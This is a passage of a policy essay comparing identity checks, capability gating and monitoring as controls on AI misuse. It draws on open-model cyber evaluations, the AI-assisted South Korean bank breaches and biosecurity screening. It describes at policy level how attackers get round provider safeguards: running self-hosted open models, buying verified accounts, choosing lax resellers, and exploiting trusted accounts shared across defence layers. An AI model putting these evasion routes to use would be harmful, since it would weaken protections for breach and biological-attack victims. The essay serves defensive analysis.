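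The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar figures in July 2026 for an earlier model, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they more closely resemble what an attacker would use an agent for.

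The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a four-month lag in cyber ability. But its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about six months behind overall, so CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about which lag is longer. They used different tests and partly different models. A lag of four to seven months fits all these results, but they don't show which abilities spread fastest.

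Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Closed models improved sharply at hacking in April 2026. When CAISI tested how well models could turn a known flaw into a working attack, the closed model Mythos Preview scored 57% and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will make the same jump. If the lag stays at 6 to 7 months, then by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best hosted models of December 2026.

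These estimates don't cover specialised biological software, much of which is already open. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A provider's checks can't stop anyone from obtaining those tools, although they may stop a novice from using an agent to run them.

### Hardware, skill and safeguards

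A strong open model needs far more computing power than a laptop has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company. An attacker can run a strong model on rented machines, or use a home computer to run a model up to a year behind the frontier, where nobody else can see it.

Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Setting up a model on a rented server takes some skill, but a person without it can pay a company that hosts open models.

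Safeguards are a weak barrier after release, since CAISI concludes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around them.

Some attackers use local models. The South Korean security firm Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used and experimented with them. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports the same finding, not a second case. Neither account shows that Kimsuky switched to local models because a provider had turned it away, and there appears to be no good published count of attackers who have switched for that reason.

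### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several South Korean financial firms. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked the campaign to an attacker who used open-source software together with commercial AI models.

The software, ARTEX, is an agent that looks for weaknesses in networks by attacking them. A Chinese security engineer published it in 2026 for learning and local testing, and warned against using it on live systems. It doesn't include a model, so users have to connect one (Reuters, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent*, Claims Journal, 2026). Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the attacker combined the tools.

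| Tool | What the attacker used it for |
|---|---|
| ARTEX | Finding weaknesses and breaking into particular services |
| DeepSeek v4.1-flash | The main model behind ARTEX |
| GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Additional sessions in Claude Code |
| Claude | Asking where to sell stolen Korean data, and writing a CV |

Claude Code is a program that can run on other companies' models, so its presence in the South Korean bank hacks doesn't show that Anthropic's model broke in. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that the published findings don't identify the model used in every session. On the available evidence, ARTEX and DeepSeek did most of the breaking in, and Claude helped with what came afterwards.

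The breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Reuters counted at least nine banks among the targets. Almost all the known victims were at two firms, about 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 victims and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). Shinhan's data included names, telephone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which would help a fraudster offer fake loans. South Korea's financial regulator warned customers about such scams.

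CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to one internet address, where the attacker had carelessly left a folder open to the public. A document in that folder pointed to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held saved Claude Code sessions. In one session the user had asked for a CV as a security researcher and supplied personal details, including an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) stresses that the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remain unconfirmed.

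The case supports part of the objection. CrowdStrike named none of the models that American companies reserve for vetted users, so stricter gating of those models would probably not have prevented the attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the developer will publish no more versions of the software, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it.

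However, the attacker doesn't seem to have run the main model privately. CrowdStrike believes the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, which could have asked who they were or noticed what they were doing. The attacks are therefore better evidence that criminals can choose a lax supplier than that they need to download a model. Nobody has shown whether the attacker tried a stricter supplier first.

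Avis (2026) argues in *Papers at the Front Door* that an identity register would have been no better at finding someone who left such files in the open. That is a fair account of how CrowdStrike traced this attacker. But an identity check may also deter people from starting, and a more careful criminal would have left investigators less evidence.

### What a delay is worth

Even if open models eventually match every ability of hosted ones, controls at the provider can give defenders time to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It lasts from when an ability first appears in the best models until it is widely available, and during it defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

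Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing model parameters and building in safeguards. She objects that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce, so a government trying to prevent its spread indefinitely would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. She compares this to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* says that real nuclear controls were enormously costly even though they could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

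Toner's alternative accepts limited delays as long as society uses them to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced models. Toner adds that defenders can gain more time to prepare by delaying general release or by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier.

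The delay before an open model matches a hosted one protects more organisations if they install fixes quickly. As an invented example, suppose a new hosted model can exploit a flaw in software at 100,000 organisations, and a fix is available. Each month, a constant share of the organisations still exposed install the fix. The table shows how many remain exposed when an open model gains the same ability.

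| Lag | 30% install each month | 30% each month, starting two months late | 50% install each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24,000 | 49,000 | 6,300 |
| 7 months | 8,200 | 16,800 | 800 |
| 10 months | 2,800 | 5,800 | 100 |

Starting installation two months late doubles the number of organisations exposed, whatever the lag. Faster installation can also help more than a longer delay, since a 50% installation rate leaves fewer organisations exposed after four months than a 30% rate does after seven. If nobody installs the fix, all 100,000 stay exposed however long the delay is. The table probably understates exposure in the later months, because organisations that have not installed the fix by then tend to be the least able to.

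Open models are already good enough to exploit some software flaws, which leaves defenders only the time between a fix's publication and its installation. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. A new technique could also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

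### Defences that do not depend on the model

Once a hospital has repaired a flaw, no model can exploit it, whether hosted or downloaded. Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Regulation can hinder such defences. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that, after the bank attacks, South Korean authorities considered easing rules on network separation so that banks could use more AI in their defences. That would carry a risk, because separating networks limits how far an intruder can get.

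Cloud and payment companies can still check customers who rent servers to run downloaded models. Criminals also need to turn what they steal into money. The attacker in South Korea was asking where to sell the data, so police action against markets for stolen data could have made the theft less profitable without any control on AI. Money-laundering controls have a poor record, which is a reason not to expect too much from payment checks alone.

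DNA screening works the same way whichever AI model designed the sequence, but only if the supplier screens orders. Edward You led the FBI's outreach to amateur biologists and helped with the 2010 screening guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he writes that the guidance dealt much better with what people were ordering than with why. He would now involve people who understand logistics and customer-vendor relations. They could help suppliers spot a buyer whose order looks harmless but whose explanation for it is implausible.

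Public health measures limit the damage if everything else fails. Toner lists vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, factories that can expand production quickly, stocks of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. Most of these take years to put in place, so a government that starts when a dangerous model appears will not finish within a seven-month buffer. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

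### Options before a model is released

Because a developer can't recall a model after publishing its parameters, precautions have to come before release.

Testing is the most straightforward option, but governments often test open models too late to affect the decision to release them. The British and American assessments of GLM-5.2 covered a model that was already public, and AISI planned to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, after its parameters were released. Such tests warn defenders, but a test before release could also persuade the developer to wait. The earlier test should include a version with the safeguards removed, because attackers may use the model that way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary vetting process does not appear to cover open models so far. Several of the strongest open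 models come from China, so American and British testers would also need Chinese developers to cooperate to test them before release.

Developers can also filter a model's training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans when training the model, which analyses and designs DNA. Chan and colleagues report that researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability, and conclude that filtering alone is not enough. Filtering can still raise the skill and effort an attacker needs. Like GRAM, it suits virology better than hacking, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming.

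In a staged release, a developer first offers the model as a hosted service, then gives the parameters to vetted researchers, and publishes them only after some months without serious misuse. This gives defenders time to prepare and a date they can plan for. But all defenders lose the rest of that time if a rival publishes a comparable model's parameters without staging the release.

### The case for open release

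Open models let outsiders check a developer's work without its permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, whereas METR could publish its review of Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic did not veto it. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to a model's parameters. Delaying an open release therefore has a safety benefit but also delays outside checks and some safety research.

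Openness also makes users less dependent on a supplier. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and no company can change or discontinue its copy. A downloaded model would have remained available to the customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June. Governments have similar concerns. Avis gives the example of Kolibri, an open model that the German company Aleph Alpha released in October for public bodies and businesses that don't want their data in American or Chinese clouds.

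In poorer countries, price and availability may matter more than privacy. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A clinic that couldn't afford the American model might be able to afford the Chinese one. Few clinics could afford the hardware to run a large model themselves, but a university or local company could host one for many users, including people whom foreign providers don't serve or whose documents they don't accept.

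Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated and opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Few hospitals also have engineers who can deploy a new model at short notice, as Hugging Face does.

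## The three controls compared on the same cases

How well KYC, gating and monitoring work depends on who is using the agent. Four invented cases show this: a novice who wants to cause an outbreak, an experienced criminal who has bought an account, an amateur biologist doing lawful work in a community laboratory, and a group running a downloaded model.

### A novice with a harmful biological aim

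The novice has a genuine passport and $20 a month but no laboratory training. The novice would pass an identity check, although having to show a passport might put them off. The trusted biology programmes are a bigger obstacle because OpenAI admits only organisations to them, so the novice can use only what is open to the public.

Gating provides most of the protection here. A classifier that blocks questions about enhancing a pathogen does so no matter who asks, and a novice is less able than an expert to proceed without the answers. Gating is weaker where an agent's ordinary abilities are enough. For example, an agent that programs well can also run freely available biological software, though often unreliably.

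Blocked requests also leave a record, and each further attempt adds evidence. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases from Anthropic of people who hid which country they were in while seeking Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. A filter that checked only the requests would have missed this concealment. But those users may not have been novices, and five known cases don't show how many went unnoticed.

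If all three controls fail, the novice still has to do the bench work. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes a former official who thinks AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of successful experiments, but it also describes the amount of manual work as a barrier to making weapons. But the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen.

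The refusals also block biology students and researchers with ordinary accounts, who ask some of the same questions. The provider can probably promise only a delay, which is more useful against a novice than against a professional because the novice is more likely to give up.

### An experienced criminal with a bought account

An extortionist who can buy a verified account doesn't need to forge anything. The provider has a real passport and selfie on file, but both belong to the seller. A physical security key makes the sale more awkward because the seller has to hand it over. Asking for a new selfie at unpredictable times would be a greater nuisance, because the extortionist would need the seller to be available whenever the provider asked.

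Gating holds a criminal who bought an ordinary account to the same restrictions as everyone else, but one who bought an account in a trusted tier gets whatever that tier allows.

Monitoring has the best chance of detecting that an account has changed hands, because the user's hours, device and tasks may change abruptly. An account opened to be sold has no earlier use to compare with, which is a good reason to give new accounts fewer abilities at first.

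The provider also has to act quickly. Suppose a bought account costs $50 and the provider takes a week to notice and ban each one. A criminal working all year would spend $2,600 on 52 accounts, which is little to someone demanding $500,000 from each victim. If the provider bans each account within an hour, accounts are still cheap, but the bans will interrupt many attacks. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the AI Security Institute's hardest test network took more than five hours.

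The people wrongly caught are those whose accounts only appear to have been sold. Someone who moves abroad and changes jobs might have to prove their identity again. A freelance security tester could look suspicious with each new client, several times a year.

### A lawful amateur with no institution

The amateur works in an office and spends her evenings at a community laboratory, engineering bacteria to detect lead in tap water. She intends no harm, so any burden the controls place on her counts against them.

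The amateur passes the identity check but has no institution to list. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for mandatory screening in which DNA suppliers would verify that each customer is a "legitimate researcher". Guerra, who led a RAND study of layered defences, also told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that access to the datasets most open to misuse should go to "legitimate scientists". It is unclear whether either phrase includes amateurs. She fails if legitimacy means a job at a recognised institution, but if it means doing lawful work competently, someone has to review her work.

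Most of her questions are harmless, but a few, such as how to move a gene between bacteria, may resemble questions that a classifier blocks. Monitoring will probably flag her more often than it flags her colleagues at the office. A reviewer may also take longer to clear her because she has no employer to confirm her story.

Her laboratory could solve much of this if a provider accepted its directors' word for one named project lasting a few months. Vouching for one project asks less of the directors than vouching for her in general, and the provider could compare her activity with that project.

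### A group running a downloaded model

A group that runs a model on its own machines has no account with the developer, so none of the three controls applies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes technical safeguards, which developers build into models and services, from societal safeguards outside them, such as supply-chain security. Only the societal safeguards still apply to this group.

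DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories can still stop or delay a biological project that needs outside materials or machines, but a group that breaks into networks from its own computers needs neither. Guerra also concedes that some people can grow biological materials themselves and others know enough to design a dangerous pathogen without AI.

Guerra therefore proposes limiting access to data before models are trained on it. Models that design viruses learn from curated datasets of genetic sequences, which can include how deadly or transmissible a virus has been. Limiting access to new datasets like these could restrict what future downloadable models learn, though it can't recall copies that people already have. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, and Owens reports that open tools and data, including those from universities, cause more concern.

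The burden of restricting data would fall on scientists. American policymakers treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the start, but biologists have mostly shared their data because sharing helps them cure diseases. A rule covering only the few most dangerous datasets would interfere much less with that work than checks on everyone who downloads a model.

### The controls side by side

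The four cases and the precedents from biology suggest the following comparison.

| | KYC | Capability gating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The person | The ability | The use |
| What it needs | Reliable documents, and proof that their owner is the one using the account | An ability that the provider can separate from ordinary work | Records, enough time to compare them, and people to review flags |
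| Typical failure | The documents are genuine but the user is someone else, or has lied about the purpose | A harmful project needs only permitted abilities | The provider notices too late, or has too many false alarms to check |
| Cost to honest users | Less privacy, and exclusion of people without the right papers | Refusals and weaker answers | Strangers may read private conversations, and some bans are mistakes |
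| At a billion users | Software can do the checks, but a small error rate excludes millions | Works at any size, though errors grow with the number of requests | Software can search everything, but people can review only a tiny part |
| Closest biological precedent | Customer screening by DNA suppliers | Sequence screening, and the limit to Biosafety Level 1 work in community laboratories | A cloud laboratory's records of whole experiments |

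Refusing customers restricts access to DNA more effectively than access to AI because DNA is a physical good. If every supplier refuses a customer, that customer can't get the DNA unless they can make or copy it themselves. A customer refused by an AI provider may get the same information from a textbook, another agent or a downloaded model, and can then send it to many people. More than 700 companies supply DNA, which is a lot to regulate, but each needs equipment, chemicals and a way to deliver its product, whereas copying a model takes only storage and an internet connection.

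The time available for a decision also differs. A DNA supplier can spend a day questioning a buyer, who already expects to wait for a parcel. People expect an agent to start within seconds, so software has to make nearly all the decisions, and any human review usually comes afterwards.

An AI provider has one advantage over a DNA supplier, which loses control once the parcel leaves. A hosted agent has to keep running on the provider's computers until the job is done, so the provider can stop a long break-in partway through. This doesn't help when the customer wanted only a single answer, because the provider can't take it back once it is delivered.

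### When layers help

Bengio and colleagues compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but something that passes through one will probably hit the next unless the holes line up.

If three layers each stop 80% of the attackers who reach them, and their failures are unrelated, the share that gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if 10% of attackers hold a trusted account that all three layers accept, all of those get through, along with 0.8% of the other 90%. That shared weakness raises the total to about 10.7%, roughly 13 times as high.

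| Arrangement | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.8% |
| Three layers, with 10% of attackers holding a trusted account | 10.7% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that also accepts the trusted account | 10.1% |
| Three layers, with the trusted share cut to 5% | 5.8% |
| Three layers and the original 10%, plus a fourth layer that ignores the trusted account | 2.1% |

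A fourth layer is nearly useless if it lets through the same trusted people as the other three, but a layer with an independent check cuts the leak to a fifth. A DNA supplier could provide such a check, because a trusted account with an AI company doesn't entitle anyone to a dangerous gene. But if both companies accept the same university post as grounds for trust, a malicious member of staff passes both checks, and the supplier's check adds much less protection than it appears to.

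Shared weaknesses can be hard to notice. One classifier may both enforce a gate and raise monitoring alerts, so a request it misclassifies gets past both layers. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same company to check identity documents, so a forgery that fooled it might work at both.

Attackers can also look for a route with fewer layers of protection. The Belfer Center warns that malicious actors can exploit DNA suppliers with weak safeguards if sequence screening is not combined with measures such as verifying customers and detecting split orders.

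The 0.8% figure is also for a single attempt. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a RAND analysis by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which concluded that biology currently favours the attacker, and compares biology with computer security, where an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker facing these three layers would have about a 55% chance of getting through at least once. If the first failure led to a lasting ban everywhere, the chance would stay at 0.8%. Linking an attacker's attempts to each other may therefore reduce the risk more than adding another filter.

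### RAND's study of layered defences

RAND's August 2026 study applies the idea of layered safeguards to AI-assisted biological attacks. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the study covers only events at least about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic and focuses on preventing a release.

The analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life-science research is close to America's. They then considered which attackers a defence could disrupt and which it could deter. A lack of information and materials may block a person with little training. Well-funded groups and state programmes mostly can't be blocked, so governments have to deter them. Ideologically driven groups outside government tend to be fairly easy to disrupt but hard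 to deter.

The study proposes nine defences in four classes, which Owens describes as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterrence. Of an AI company's three controls, gating and KYC belong mostly to the first class and monitoring to the third. DNA screening belongs to the second. None of the company's three controls does much to deter a state, which helps explain why RAND treats public health preparedness as a defence against attack as well as a response to one.

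Early detection and tools for tracing an engineered virus to its source deter attackers by making them more likely to be caught. A fast medical response also deters them, because it makes an attack less likely to achieve anything. Guerra argues that governments have to demonstrate this ability by containing natural outbreaks, and cites fast-track funding for a vaccine against Ebola in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from a Harvard team, similarly treats prevention as one part of a strategy that also covers detection, attribution, response and recovery.

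RAND's case for pooling warning signs applies to trusted accounts. An AI company, a DNA supplier and a government agency may each notice something about a malicious scientist that seems insignificant on its own, and recognise the pattern only when they share what they have seen. Pooling these signs would be one of the few ways to catch someone whom every layer trusts.

ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of the nine defences need more than four years to build and that several weaken if the United States acts alone. Open models trail the best hosted ones by months, so work on the slow defences would have to start well before the danger they address is clear. Guerra thinks there is still time, because AI models can't yet design viruses that infect humans. In the experiment that prompted the warning, published in August, leading scientists with excellent equipment used AI to design viruses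 that infect bacteria, and tested hundreds of designs.

Some useful measures need less preparation. The priorities in a separate RAND study, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), include filters for biological design tools, enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment, and a check of design records before anyone makes the DNA. Enforcing existing rules looks easiest to start with.

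### Light checks for everyone or strict checks for a few abilities

A government could require every user of an agent to pass a light identity check, or it could leave most abilities open and require strict checks for a few, such as advanced virology and breaking into networks.

The way criminals have used agents supports universal checks. The beginner who breached 14 companies used ordinary coding agents and vague prompts. The operator who broke into nine Mexican agencies relied partly on a model that was no longer its maker's newest. A list of restricted abilities drawn up in advance might have covered neither case. Universal checks don't require anyone to predict which abilities will prove dangerous. They also make bans last, and they spread the inconvenience across all users instead of concentrating it on biologists and security researchers. If the law required checks, companies would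 no longer lose business by asking for them. The Belfer Center describes companies' own safety policies as useful but vulnerable to competitive pressure.

Targeted checks can wrongly exclude fewer people than a light check on everyone, even with a higher error rate. A light check that wrongly rejected 0.5% of a billion users would shut 5 million people out of agents altogether. If 2 million people applied for restricted abilities, a strict check that wrongly refused one in ten would exclude 200,000, all of whom could still use an ordinary agent. With fewer people to examine, a provider can telephone an employer or read a research plan, which gives it a better chance of catching a criminal who would pass a light check with a bought passport. Everyone else can ask about an illness or a violent husband without showing identification.

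Downloadable models also undermine targeted checks less than universal ones. Someone who dislikes showing a passport for ordinary help can find an adequate free model, so a universal check may lead them to use AI where no provider can see what they do. The best restricted abilities have no free equivalent for some months, so a strict check can limit who uses them during that time.

Strict checks still have a drawback, because a dangerous ability may be the one that honest specialists want most. Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Owens reports that the company does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model. A small drug company that fails the vetting cannot use a tool that its larger competitors have.

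Much of the disagreement is about which harm matters more. Targeted checks are clearly better if the main danger is a rare catastrophe that requires unusual abilities. Universal checks are more useful if the main danger is a large volume of theft and extortion with ordinary agents, though professionals would still buy their way past them. For biology, the targeted policy seems right, because few people need the most dangerous abilities and a single failure could do great harm.

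The choice is less clear for hacking, because the dangerous ability overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A provider could add an identity check when an account behaves suspiciously, as Anthropic already does with some flagged customers. This would catch some of the criminals whom a list of restricted abilities misses, without making a billion people prove their identity. It would mainly burden security researchers, whose lawful work can look just as suspicious, so a check they have already passed should count if they are flagged again.
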